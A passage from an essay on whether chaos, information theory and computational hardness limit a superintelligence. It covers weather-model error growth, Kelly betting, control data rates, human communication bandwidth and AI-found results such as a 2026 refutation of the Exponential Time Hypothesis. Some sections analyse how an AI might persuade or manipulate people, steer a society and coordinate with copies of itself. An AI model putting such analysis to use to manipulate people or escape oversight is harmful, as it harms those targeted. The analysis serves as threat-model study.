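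None of the six networks consistently reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors. In some, the differences grew slowly and at a constant rate, so the horizon kept lengthening with every improvement in precision, as in the pinball formula. Others showed fast early growth, but it came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. In two models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. Chen and colleagues found that four newer models, designed to produce a range of possible forecasts, also had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth. Both tests used weather from a single date, 26 June 2021, so they give little evidence of how results vary between seasons.

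Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest this happens because the training data leave out small, fast motions. The networks learn the average effect of those motions on large weather patterns but not how errors spread from them, which makes their forecasts more accurate. In a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, learned a system in which errors grew about eight times too slowly. A network trained on the full data had realistic error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

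Pangu-Weather, whose versions step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time, shows a similar trade-off. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, small errors began to grow faster, much as in physical models, while the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the one-hour version needs 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour version to cover a day, so its own errors have more chances to build up.

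They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. This should be practically impossible for a physical model, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and small errors grow very quickly when the equations run in reverse. Their network still produced useful reconstructions up to 6.5 days back, compared with useful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead. It had evidently learned a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere.

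The practical horizon for real forecasts of daily weather is still no more than about two weeks. Machine-learned models appear to allow a longer one partly because they fail to represent the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors that is supposed to set the limit. This doesn't prove that the limit is where Lorenz put it. The evidence for such rapid growth comes largely from physical simulations, which have shortcomings of their own, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that a network is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a simulation. But a network without the butterfly effect would suggest a distant horizon whether or not the real atmosphere had one, so its behaviour can't show where the real limit is.

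### Chaos in neurons and people

Most fears about superintelligence have more to do with people than with weather. Heninger and Johnson extend the argument to the brain, and their claims vary a good deal in strength.

The evidence for chaos in the nervous system is strongest for its small parts. Researchers report that single neurons, small networks of neurons, and neurons in the sense organs of living animals can all behave chaotically, though not in all circumstances.

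Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic is an open question. For atomic-scale randomness to affect what someone does, chaos would have to amplify it at every level, from molecules to cells to large networks. A non-chaotic level anywhere in between could stop the process. They conjecture that chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, and that some human abilities plausibly depend on amplified atomic randomness.

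Their suggestion that unpredictable people would be harder to manipulate rests on these conjectures, and it concerns "precise, long-term control" over a person. Chaos would make it hard to plan a conversation so that someone says a particular sentence three weeks later. It would be much less of an obstacle to getting someone to click a link or lend money, which only requires people to respond in a certain way often enough. A persuader can also watch how the listener reacts and change course, or approach a thousand people and need only one to agree. Chaos in neurons does not predict how persuasive AI systems are in practice, so this has to be tested by experiment.

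A system that is chaotic at a small scale can also be predictable at a larger one. The molecules in a tyre collide chaotically, but the tyre's pressure is steady. Similarly, we can predict that most drivers will stop at a red light without predicting what their individual neurons will do.

Heninger and Johnson point out that chaos could also make it harder to copy a brain in software, which requires a simplified model of each neuron. If neurons amplify tiny disturbances in complicated ways, no simple model may be good enough, and the copy might have to represent proteins or even atoms. This would be a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will do next, but less serious for a copy that only had to behave like a typical person. As they note, the general behaviour of a simple chaotic system is relatively easy to imitate even when its exact path is unpredictable. They warn that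 such imitation fails for chaos whose statistics also change unpredictably, and nobody knows which kind a brain has.

### What stays predictable

Beyond the prediction horizon, a forecaster can't predict the details of a chaotic system but can often still predict a great deal else about it. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Lorenz separated out the regular daily and yearly cycles, which anyone can extrapolate, and then looked for anything else that might remain predictable.

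Slowly changing conditions may make average weather predictable further ahead than daily weather. Sea surface temperature, for example, affects the weather and usually changes more slowly. If a warm patch of ocean makes a wet season more likely, a forecaster who knows the patch will persist can predict a wetter season than usual without knowing which days will be wet. Lorenz thought that averages over different periods could have different horizons. Annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. His safest example was the forecast that the next ice age will not begin within the next century.

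Lorenz also distinguished predicting what will happen next from predicting how a system's statistics would respond to a change. A climate model can estimate the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air without forecasting any particular storm. Planners often need this second kind of prediction, because a government choosing between two policies, or an AI choosing between two strategies, mostly has to know which would do better on average.

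Even averages can be unpredictable, because some systems have more than one stable pattern of behaviour and chance may determine which one they settle into. Lorenz mentioned a conjecture that the Earth's climate switches between glacial and interglacial patterns in roughly this way, staying in each for a long time. In a system like this, a forecaster with excellent statistics from one pattern could be badly wrong about the other.

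Knowing when a forecast is reliable also helps. Palmer explains that weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The faster the results spread apart, the less predictable the atmosphere is at that time. The resulting probabilities, if reliable, let relief agencies act well without certainty. The agencies now send food, medicine and shelter before a disaster, once the chance of extreme weather passes a threshold they have set in advance.

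### Avoiding the chaotic part of the game

Heninger agrees with the critics on LessWrong that good pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flipper, and repeat. The 12-bounce limit on prediction still holds, but it rarely affects them because they play this way.

Heninger still sees this as a limit on skill, since the player has to give up part of the table. The critics think it undermines any general conclusion about power. They object that people can't predict chaotic systems either, yet have still built cities and won wars. Chaos would protect people from a superintelligence only if every route to its goal went through an unpredictable system and it could not make that system more predictable. Rapidly vibrating the pivot of a double pendulum, for example, can hold it upright, although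 it moves chaotically when it swings freely.

The critics seem right that unpredictability does not by itself limit skill, but it does limit some plans, such as those that need each person in a long chain to react exactly as expected. A planner can often find a workaround, or a plan that allows for correcting errors as they appear, but the safer plan may be slower, more expensive or easier for opponents to notice.

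People still disagree about how much useful regularity remains undiscovered in systems that are not chaotic, or in chaotic systems within the prediction horizon. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have overlooked. Machine-learned weather models found such patterns in existing records, without a new theory of the atmosphere. The horizon formula does not estimate how much more there is to find.

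## What information theory limits: learning, betting, steering and talking

Nobody can get more information from a set of records than it contains, and information theory gives a way to calculate that amount. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, founded the field with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). The unit of information is the bit, the amount someone learns from hearing how a fair coin landed. Identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so identifying one of eight takes 3 bits and one of a million takes about 20.

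When some possibilities are more likely than others, the average is lower. It equals the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum is over all of them. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because its result is usually predictable.

### The capacity of a noisy link

Shannon proved that every noisy link has a *channel capacity*, the greatest number of bits per second that it can carry reliably. For a link with a bandwidth of B hertz, a signal of power S and random background noise of power N, the capacity is

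C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

A suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below this one, though it adds some delay. No code can do this at higher rates, however intelligent its designer. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 30,000 bits per second.

Extra power helps very little, because it appears inside the logarithm. Doubling the signal power adds only about 3,000 bits per second, and doubling the capacity would require a thousand times the power. Extra bandwidth helps more, although a wider band also lets in more noise. If the sender spread the same power over an unlimited band, the capacity would approach a limit of 4.3 million bits per second.

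The 3,000 hertz figure came from the telephone companies' equipment, which filtered out higher frequencies. Broadband services later used those frequencies to send millions of bits per second over the same copper wires. The theorem was correct throughout, but the limit of 30,000 bits per second applied only to the filtered line, and the wire itself could carry far more.

### What data can reveal

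*Mutual information* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If X is some fact about the world and Y is a set of data, then

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

which is the uncertainty about X before seeing the data minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Now suppose someone computes a conclusion Z from the data alone. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

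The proof is short. Anyone who has the data can compute the conclusion, so the data and conclusion together contain exactly as much information about X as the data alone. The conclusion alone can't contain more than the two together, so it can't contain more than the data.

This holds for every method of analysis, and so for every level of intelligence. If two number plates would produce the same blurred photograph, nobody can tell from the photograph alone which one it shows. But the inequality applies to everything the analyst knows, so a system that also knows which cars usually park in that street may identify the plate easily. A superintelligence with access to most of what people have written would start with a great deal of data, so the ceiling on what it could infer would be high.

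The limit set by the data can also be far above what anyone has achieved. Machine-learned weather models improved forecasts by using information in the records that earlier methods had left unused. Sometimes the information is present but nobody can extract it. Usually only one key turns an encrypted message of ordinary length into sensible text, so the message determines its contents, but finding that key takes too long.

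The same reasoning gives a minimum number of experiments. A test with two possible results yields at most one bit. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) illustrates this with the game Twenty Questions, in which 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one item among 2²⁰, or about a million. Testing a million equally likely hypotheses one at a time takes about half a million tests on average, but a researcher who can always devise a test that rules out half of those remaining needs only 20. Better tests can therefore greatly reduce the number needed, but even a superintelligence could not reliably find the right hypothesis with 19 two-result tests.

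If each test takes a month, 20 tests in a row take 20 months. A researcher who could design all of them in advance could run them at the same time and finish in a month. Often, though, no test divides the hypotheses so neatly, and the minimum number of tests is higher.

Learning in general also has a theoretical ceiling. Genewein and colleagues describe Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights as data arrive. No method makes fewer prediction errors from the same data, on average across all computable environments weighted in the same way. But no computer can run it exactly, and brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computation for each small improvement. We can therefore infer little from this ceiling about how much better than people a practical system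 could learn.

### What a prediction is worth to a gambler

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) calculates the value of information to someone who can bet on it. Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before they become public, while other people still accept bets at the old odds. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler bets everything each time and doubles the money with each bet. After N bets the money has grown by a factor of 2^N, which is a growth rate of one bit per bet.

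Now suppose the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. Betting everything still gives the highest average winnings, but a single wrong message leaves the gambler with nothing. If q is 0.6, the gambler's average wealth after 35 bets is about 590 times the original stake, but the chance of having any money left is about one in 58 million.

A gambler who plays for long-run growth bets only a fraction f of the money each time. Each win multiplies the money by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the long-run growth rate, in doublings per bet, is

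G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f).

The best choice is f = q − p, which gives

G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q.

This is exactly the mutual information between the wire's message and the result of the game. At 60% accuracy, the gambler should bet a fifth of the money each time. The money then grows at a rate of about 0.029 bits per bet, doubling in about 35 bets.

| Accuracy at even odds | Best fraction to bet | Growth in bits per bet | Bets needed to double the money |
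|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.0003 | about 3,500 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | 35 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.19 | 6 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 2 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

When accuracy is near 50%, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the advantage over chance. A predictor with 60% accuracy has ten times the advantage of one with 51%, so its money grows about a hundred times as fast.

The result extends to other odds and to events with more than two outcomes. Tune (2013) explains in the lecture notes *Information Theory* that side information can raise the best growth rate by its mutual information with the outcome, which can't exceed the capacity of the channel that delivers it. A gambler who uses the information badly will gain less. *The Kelly Criterion*, a Stanford University page, gives the example of a player who starts with $100 and bets 300 times on a coin that lands heads 60%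 of the time. Betting $1 each time earns $60 on average. Betting a fifth of the money each time would turn the $100 into about $42,000 if the coin landed heads the expected 180 times.

The limit of one bit per bet restricts the growth from each bet, but not the total after many bets. At 60% accuracy, a dollar would become a trillion dollars after about 1,400 bets, though people would stop offering even odds long before then. Kelly notes that repeated betting on an underpriced outcome makes its odds worse, and that something similar probably happens in the stock market. The theory also requires the gambler to reinvest the winnings. If the organiser keeps part of each stake, a small advantage may be worth nothing. For example, at a track that kept a sixth of all the money, a predictor with 60% accuracy would have no bet worth making.

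A system trying to get rich by forecasting is likely to exhaust the money others will bet against it well before it runs out of information.

### Steering an unstable system

A forecaster has to collect all the necessary information at the start, while someone steering can look again after every step. This makes a very large difference in a chaotic system.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure control by how much it reduces the entropy of a system, meaning the uncertainty about what state it is in. They compare open-loop control, which acts without looking at the system, with closed-loop control, which measures the system and responds. If ΔH is the reduction in entropy and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller, then

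ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

Each bit the controller gathers can remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed without looking.

A switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because the switch is still equally likely to be on or off after either action. Looking provides one bit of information, which is enough to turn the switch off every time. A controller with a reset button that always turns the switch off would not need to look. So the information needed for control depends on the available actions.

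In a chaotic system, small errors may keep growing under every available action. Touchette and Lloyd show that a controller cannot control such a system without observing it. To hold the system near a target, the controller must receive at least as many bits per step as the system's Lyapunov exponent, in bits, under the least unstable action available.

The data-rate theorem makes the requirement exact for simpler systems. Girish Nair and Robin Evans are among those who proved versions of it, and *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews them. Suppose that errors in several independent directions grow by factors a₁, a₂ and so on at each step. Holding the system steady requires a data rate of at least

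R = log₂ a₁ + log₂ a₂ + …

bits per step, counting only directions in which errors grow. An error that shrinks by itself costs nothing.

If the error grows fivefold per step, as it does at each bounce in the pinball example, the minimum is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per step. Suppose the controller knows the error lies within some interval. After one step, that interval is five times as wide. A message of R bits can identify which of 2^R equal parts contains the error, and the controller can then push that part back to the target. To keep the interval from growing, 2^R must be at least 5, so three bits per step are enough.

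Forecasting the same system 100 steps ahead would require all 230 or so bits in one measurement at the start. Keeping the error within 2 centimetres would mean measuring the starting position to about 10⁻⁷² metres, which is physically impossible. A controller can collect the same number of bits from 100 crude measurements, each of which only has to identify the right fifth of the interval. Chaos therefore rules out a long forecast from a single measurement, but it limits someone who can keep measuring and correcting much less.

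This requires a strong enough actuator, the part of the system that does the pushing. If the error grows fivefold per step and the largest possible push is U, an error x becomes 5x − U after the strongest correction. The error shrinks only if x is less than U/4. Beyond that point, the controller can't bring the system back, even with an exact measurement of its state.

The response must also be fast enough. A 1.2-metre broom balanced on a palm doubles its tilt about every fifth of a second, so keeping it upright takes about 5 bits per second in each of the two directions in which it can tip, or 10 in total. An 18-centimetre pencil needs about 26 bits per second in total. If the hand takes a fifth of a second to react, the broom's tilt doubles in that time and the pencil's grows sixfold. A more intelligent person could better predict the pencil's fall during the delay, but their hand would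 still have to move in time.

Unreliable measurements cause a different problem. Suppose one measurement in a hundred fails to arrive. Two failures in a row are a hundred times rarer than one, but they let the error grow five times larger, so errors ten times as large are only about 700 times as rare. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that large errors become rare only this slowly, at best, over a broad class of noisy channels that can't guarantee error-free delivery at any rate. Since the actuator can correct errors only up to a certain size, a controller that usually succeeds may eventually lose control of the system permanently.

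Touchette and Lloyd's later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, left two topics for future work: controllers that remember, learn and adapt, and systems of many interacting parts. Related limits do cover learning. According to *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020), information-theoretic limits on how well a controller can suppress disturbances apply to any stabilising controller without access to the future, including one trained by machine learning.

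Applying the exact formulas to politics or an economy would be a mistake. In a linear system, where effects stay proportional to causes, holding the state near a target and bringing it back from far away require the same minimum data rate. *Invariance Properties* stresses that these are fundamentally different problems in nonlinear systems. The formula also requires a list of the system's growth factors, which nobody has for a society. An opponent makes control harder, because each move the controller could not have predicted adds uncertainty that the controller has to remove. Still, a planner that watches a society closely and can act often may steer it well even with poor long-range forecasts. It does need effective ways to intervene, which are usually scarcer than data.

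### How fast people communicate

A system that acts through people has to get information into their heads. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, measured how fast speech conveys information. They recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading similar short texts aloud, and multiplied syllables per second by the average number of bits per syllable. CNRS, the French national research organisation, describes 5 bits per syllable as equivalent to a choice among 32 syllables, and 8 bits as a choice among 256.

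Languages with less information per syllable were spoken faster. Basque had 4.8 bits per syllable and Vietnamese 8.0, but the average rate across all the languages studied was about 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.

Zheng and Meister report a lower rate for human behaviour in general, about 10 bits per second. They count only information that affects the result of a task. A typist at 120 words a minute presses about 10 keys a second, and English has about one bit per character because it is so predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. In a blindfolded Rubik's Cube contest, a competitor took in one of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in 5.5 seconds, which is 12 bits per second. A record-holder memorising a shuffled pack of cards took in 18 bits per second, and professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10.

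Speech at a comfortable pace for a presentation carries 13 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method. Coupé and colleagues get three times as much, partly because they account for how well one syllable predicts the next within a word but not for grammar and meaning, which make speech still more predictable. Neither figure includes tone of voice or facial expression.

The senses take in about a billion bits per second, so people seem to use about one bit in every hundred million. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, but he told The New York Times (2024) that the count leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate.

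It is less clear whether the rate is constant. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that people following a moving target processed errors at a higher rate when the task was harder. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, points out that existing estimates all come from people using their natural bodies and fixed equipment. The figure of 10 bits per second is a pattern found in experiments, and no theorem prevents a different interface from exceeding it. Zheng and Meister suspect that the bottleneck is in the brain, and joke that typing through an advanced brain implant may end up about as fast as a phone call.

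In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) compares how fast people communicate with how fast they think. Lawrence puts the computing power needed to simulate a brain at roughly 10¹⁸ operations per second, and human communication at about 100 bits per second. The ratio, which Lawrence calls the embodiment factor, is about 10¹⁶. For an ordinary computer, which performs 10¹⁰ operations and communicates 10⁹ bits per second, it is about 10.

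At a ratio of 10¹⁶, communicating one second of a person's computation would take about 300 million years. Lawrence's later lecture *The AI Moment* puts it at 5 billion years, so the estimate is very rough. The ratio compares operations with bits, which are different units, and simulating a brain may take far more operations than the useful work the brain does. Using the lower, synapse-based counts of brain activity would reduce the ratio to around 10¹² or 10¹³. Even then, people can share only a tiny fraction of what their brains compute, while computers can share a large part of what they compute.

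### When a slow channel is enough

The low capacity of speech limits persuasion less than one might expect. Picking one message out of a million takes 20 bits, or about half a second of speech at the rate Coupé and colleagues measured. Even at 13 bits per second, a speaker can choose among about 10²³⁵ messages in one minute. That capacity does not limit how much computation an AI could use to choose a message before speaking. It also does not determine whether any of those messages would change a particular listener's mind.

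A few bits can also convey a great deal when two people already know the same things. Lawrence retells a scene described by the screenwriter Beau Willimon. Someone comes home to a partner whose mother has been seriously ill, finds the partner sitting in silence, and goes to make their favourite hot drink. The partner hears the kettle and bursts into tears, realising that the other person already knows what has happened. The sound of the kettle carries little information by itself, but it is enough because each of them has a detailed model of the other.

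An AI would need a comparable model of its listener, and by the data-processing inequality it can't infer more about someone than its data contain. Identifying one person among 8 billion takes only 33 bits. Learning what that person fears and whom they trust takes many more, but years of messages and purchases may well contain enough information.

Capacity does become a serious limit when people must absorb a lot of new material. A 100,000-word book contains about 500,000 bits by Zheng and Meister's count, and reading it aloud takes more than ten hours. A plan that depends on people learning a long technical procedure can't go faster than they learn. But this limit applies to each listener separately, and many copies of an AI can talk to many people at once.

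This limit does not apply when machines communicate with each other. A link of one gigabit per second, the speed Lawrence assumes for an ordinary computer, could transmit the text of the same book in half a millisecond. Genewein and colleagues add that identical AI systems could share their experiences directly, including the changes each makes to its own network while learning. Members of a human organisation have to put what they know into words, and each member can take in only a small part of it. A group of AI systems could coordinate while losing far less information, so machines have a lot of room to surpass human communication.

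## Computational hardness: what is proved, what is conjectured, and what fell in 2026

Information theory does not count the computation needed to extract an answer from data. For many problems that computation is the main obstacle, and computational complexity theory studies how it grows with the size of the problem.

### P, NP and satisfiability

The standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT. It has a set of on-off switches, called variables, and a list of conditions, called clauses. Each condition involves at most three switches, for example "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition.

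Checking a proposed setting is easy, because a computer only has to go down the list, but finding one that works can be much harder. With n variables there are 2^n settings, so each extra variable doubles the number. For 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that tested a billion billion settings per second would need about 40,000 years to try them all.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. If an algorithm takes n³ steps, doubling n multiplies the work by eight. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

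3-SAT is important because many other problems can be rewritten as 3-SAT. Suppose someone wants to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. They can give each country three variables, one per colour. One clause per country requires it to have at least one colour, and further clauses forbid each pair of neighbours from sharing red, green or blue. Any setting that meets all the clauses gives a valid colouring.

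A theorem from 1971 extends this kind of translation to every problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if every NP problem translates into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow puts the number of known NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). One is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Either all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms or none do.

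Most researchers believe that no NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm, and therefore that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Bill Gasarch gave two main reasons for this belief in a draft from about 2024, published in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Fortnow. The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed. The second, which he finds more persuasive, is that a fast algorithm for any one of these problems would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

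### What has been proved

Some limits on computation are theorems. Turing proved, for example, that no program can always predict correctly whether a given program will stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that it will stop and stopping if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. The proof holds however fast or clever H is, so it applies to a superintelligence too.

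Rice's theorem extends this to practically every question about what a program computes. People can still understand particular programs despite both theorems, but Fortnow suggests in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that neural networks are harder to understand than most well-designed programs, because we can mostly learn about them only by watching what they do.

A proved limit can also depend on a narrow premise. A list of a million items has 1,000,000! possible orders, and comparing two items yields at most one bit. Any method that sorts only by comparing pairs therefore needs at least 18.5 million comparisons for some lists. But if the items are whole numbers between one and a million, a program can sort them by putting each in a numbered bin, without comparing any of them.

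Nobody has even proved that 3-SAT can't be solved in polynomial time. Such a proof would have to show that every possible fast algorithm fails, including every neural network of manageable size. Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see one "by man or machine", and compares pointing language models at the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that proving the best way to stack spheres once looked just as hopeless, because a proof had to rule out every possible better arrangement. The reader seems right that Fortnow's confidence is hard to justify, because his reasons are about the methods people have now.

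### Hard in the worst case, easy on most days

Complexity classes describe the hardest problem of each size, as the size grows without limit. They don't determine how long a particular problem will take to solve. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, cites an extreme example from 2012, in which a program turned a planning problem into a formula with about 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. The program found a solution in 14.5 seconds without ever having to undo a choice.

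Modern solvers mostly use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses the value of a variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the combination of guesses responsible, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backs up. One failure can therefore rule out an enormous number of settings. This works well on the highly structured formulas that come from planning or checking circuits. But there are other formulas with only a few thousand variables that no known solver can handle, including some that encode the search for a cipher's key.

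This is why the answer to P versus NP might change little in practice. If P = NP, the polynomial could be so large that nobody could ever run the algorithm. If P ≠ NP, solvers could still handle nearly all the cases people care about.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, solving 3-SAT with n variables might take far fewer than 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm whose running time grows as about 1.618^n, or 2^(0.694n). For 100 variables this is about 8 × 10^20 steps, and brute force takes over a billion times as many. Later algorithms reduced the 0.694, but each still had an exponent that was a fixed fraction of n.

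In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, building on work with Francis Zane, proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. A stronger version covers clauses with more variables. If it is true, brute force would be close to the best possible method as the clauses get longer.

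ETH was popular because it gave much more precise limits than P ≠ NP. For example, finding k people who are all friends in a network of n people takes about n^k steps if you check every group of k. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that, if ETH were true, no algorithm could do fundamentally better. The stronger version of ETH implied similar limits for everyday tasks, such as counting the edits needed to turn one text into another. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger.

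Experts knew that these assumptions might be false. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the strongest of them, but that researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced proofs that ETH is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the main algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred long books. OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day. Both companies also published proofs that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify.

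For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the running time in OpenAI's paper is

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

Here O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". The first factor is a polynomial, so the second determines whether the bound contradicts ETH. Its exponent is at most a constant times n · log log n / √(log n), and the ratio log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any positive constant c, the exponent therefore eventually falls below cn, which contradicts ETH. The bound checked in Lean for OpenAI has (log log n)² in place of log log n, which allows a slightly longer running time but still refutes ETH. The stronger hypothesis is also false, because it implies ETH.

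People soon found simpler proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within two days. A month later, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof of 18 pages. The main ideas were their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It asked outside experts to organise the study of its results, including Impagliazzo and Paturi for ETH.

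### An algorithm that no computer can use

The ratio in the exponent shrinks very slowly and, with base-2 logarithms, is still 0.97 for a million variables. Even if the hidden constant were only 1, the exponent would not drop below that of the 1985 algorithm until there were about 10^26 variables.

The real algorithm is much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, uses the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate when the algorithm stops trying every possible assignment. He finds that the version that achieves the stated running time is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of bits that Lloyd's ultimate laptop could store has only 32 digits. OpenAI's algorithm is therefore brute force on any formula that a computer could store, and slower than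 the method from 1985.

It also does little for other NP-complete problems. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through n cities, still take roughly 2^n steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables to help. If n cities became n² variables, for example, an exponent only slightly smaller than n² would still be far larger than n. P = NP is no closer to a proof either, since a subexponential algorithm need not be polynomial. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of 2^√n, which is subexponential but still grows faster than every polynomial.

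Researchers trusted a false conjecture for 27 years, and its refutation did not help anyone solve a practical problem. The hundreds of limits whose proofs assumed ETH are now unproven, although many may still be true. Branwen's essay had already listed seven ways around a complexity barrier, in rough order of increasing practical importance, and had put the possibility that a widely believed conjecture is false in the least important group.

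However, Szeider's number applies to only one algorithm. ETH was a reason to think that no algorithm of this general kind existed, practical or not, and that reason is gone. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning. This is plausible, but it is a forecast. In the same post, Fortnow admits having failed to imagine, less than five years earlier, that AI would find proofs by itself.

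The refutation of ETH should also reduce confidence in P ≠ NP, because much of the evidence for both conjectures was a long record of failed attempts to disprove them. The effect should be small, because disproving ETH required an improvement on one family of problems, while P = NP would mean a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

### Other conjectures settled in 2026

AI has also confirmed a conjecture about hardness, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer. In January 2026 Gasarch expected a proof in 10 to 20 years, but one came seven months later, according to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026).

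One consequence of the Unique Games Conjecture concerns choosing as few people as possible in a network so that every friendship includes at least one of them. A simple method is to find a friendship with neither person chosen, choose both, and repeat until none remain. Any valid choice must include at least one person from each of these pairs, so the method never chooses more than twice the minimum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a noticeably better result, say 1.99 times the minimum, is NP-hard. If the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee such a result, whoever or whatever designs it. This limit applies to worst cases, and a good program may get much closer to the minimum on real networks.

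In November 2026, OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimisation. Linear programming finds the best plan under simple constraints, for example the most profitable mix of products that can be made from fixed supplies. The permitted plans form a many-sided shape with a best plan at one of its corners, and the classic simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner.

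The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that a fairly short path of edges always joins any two corners of a polytope. Gil Kalai also discusses its disproof, which Lean has checked, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (2026). The disproof means that on some polytopes, a method that moves along edges can need an extremely large number of steps, however cleverly it chooses them. OpenAI's other result is an efficient algorithm for linear programming in which the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Together, the results show that a limit on one method can be a misleading guide to how hard the problem itself is. Neither open question had much effect on ordinary users, since the simplex method usually solves real problems in a reasonable time.

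### Does hardness limit a superintelligence?

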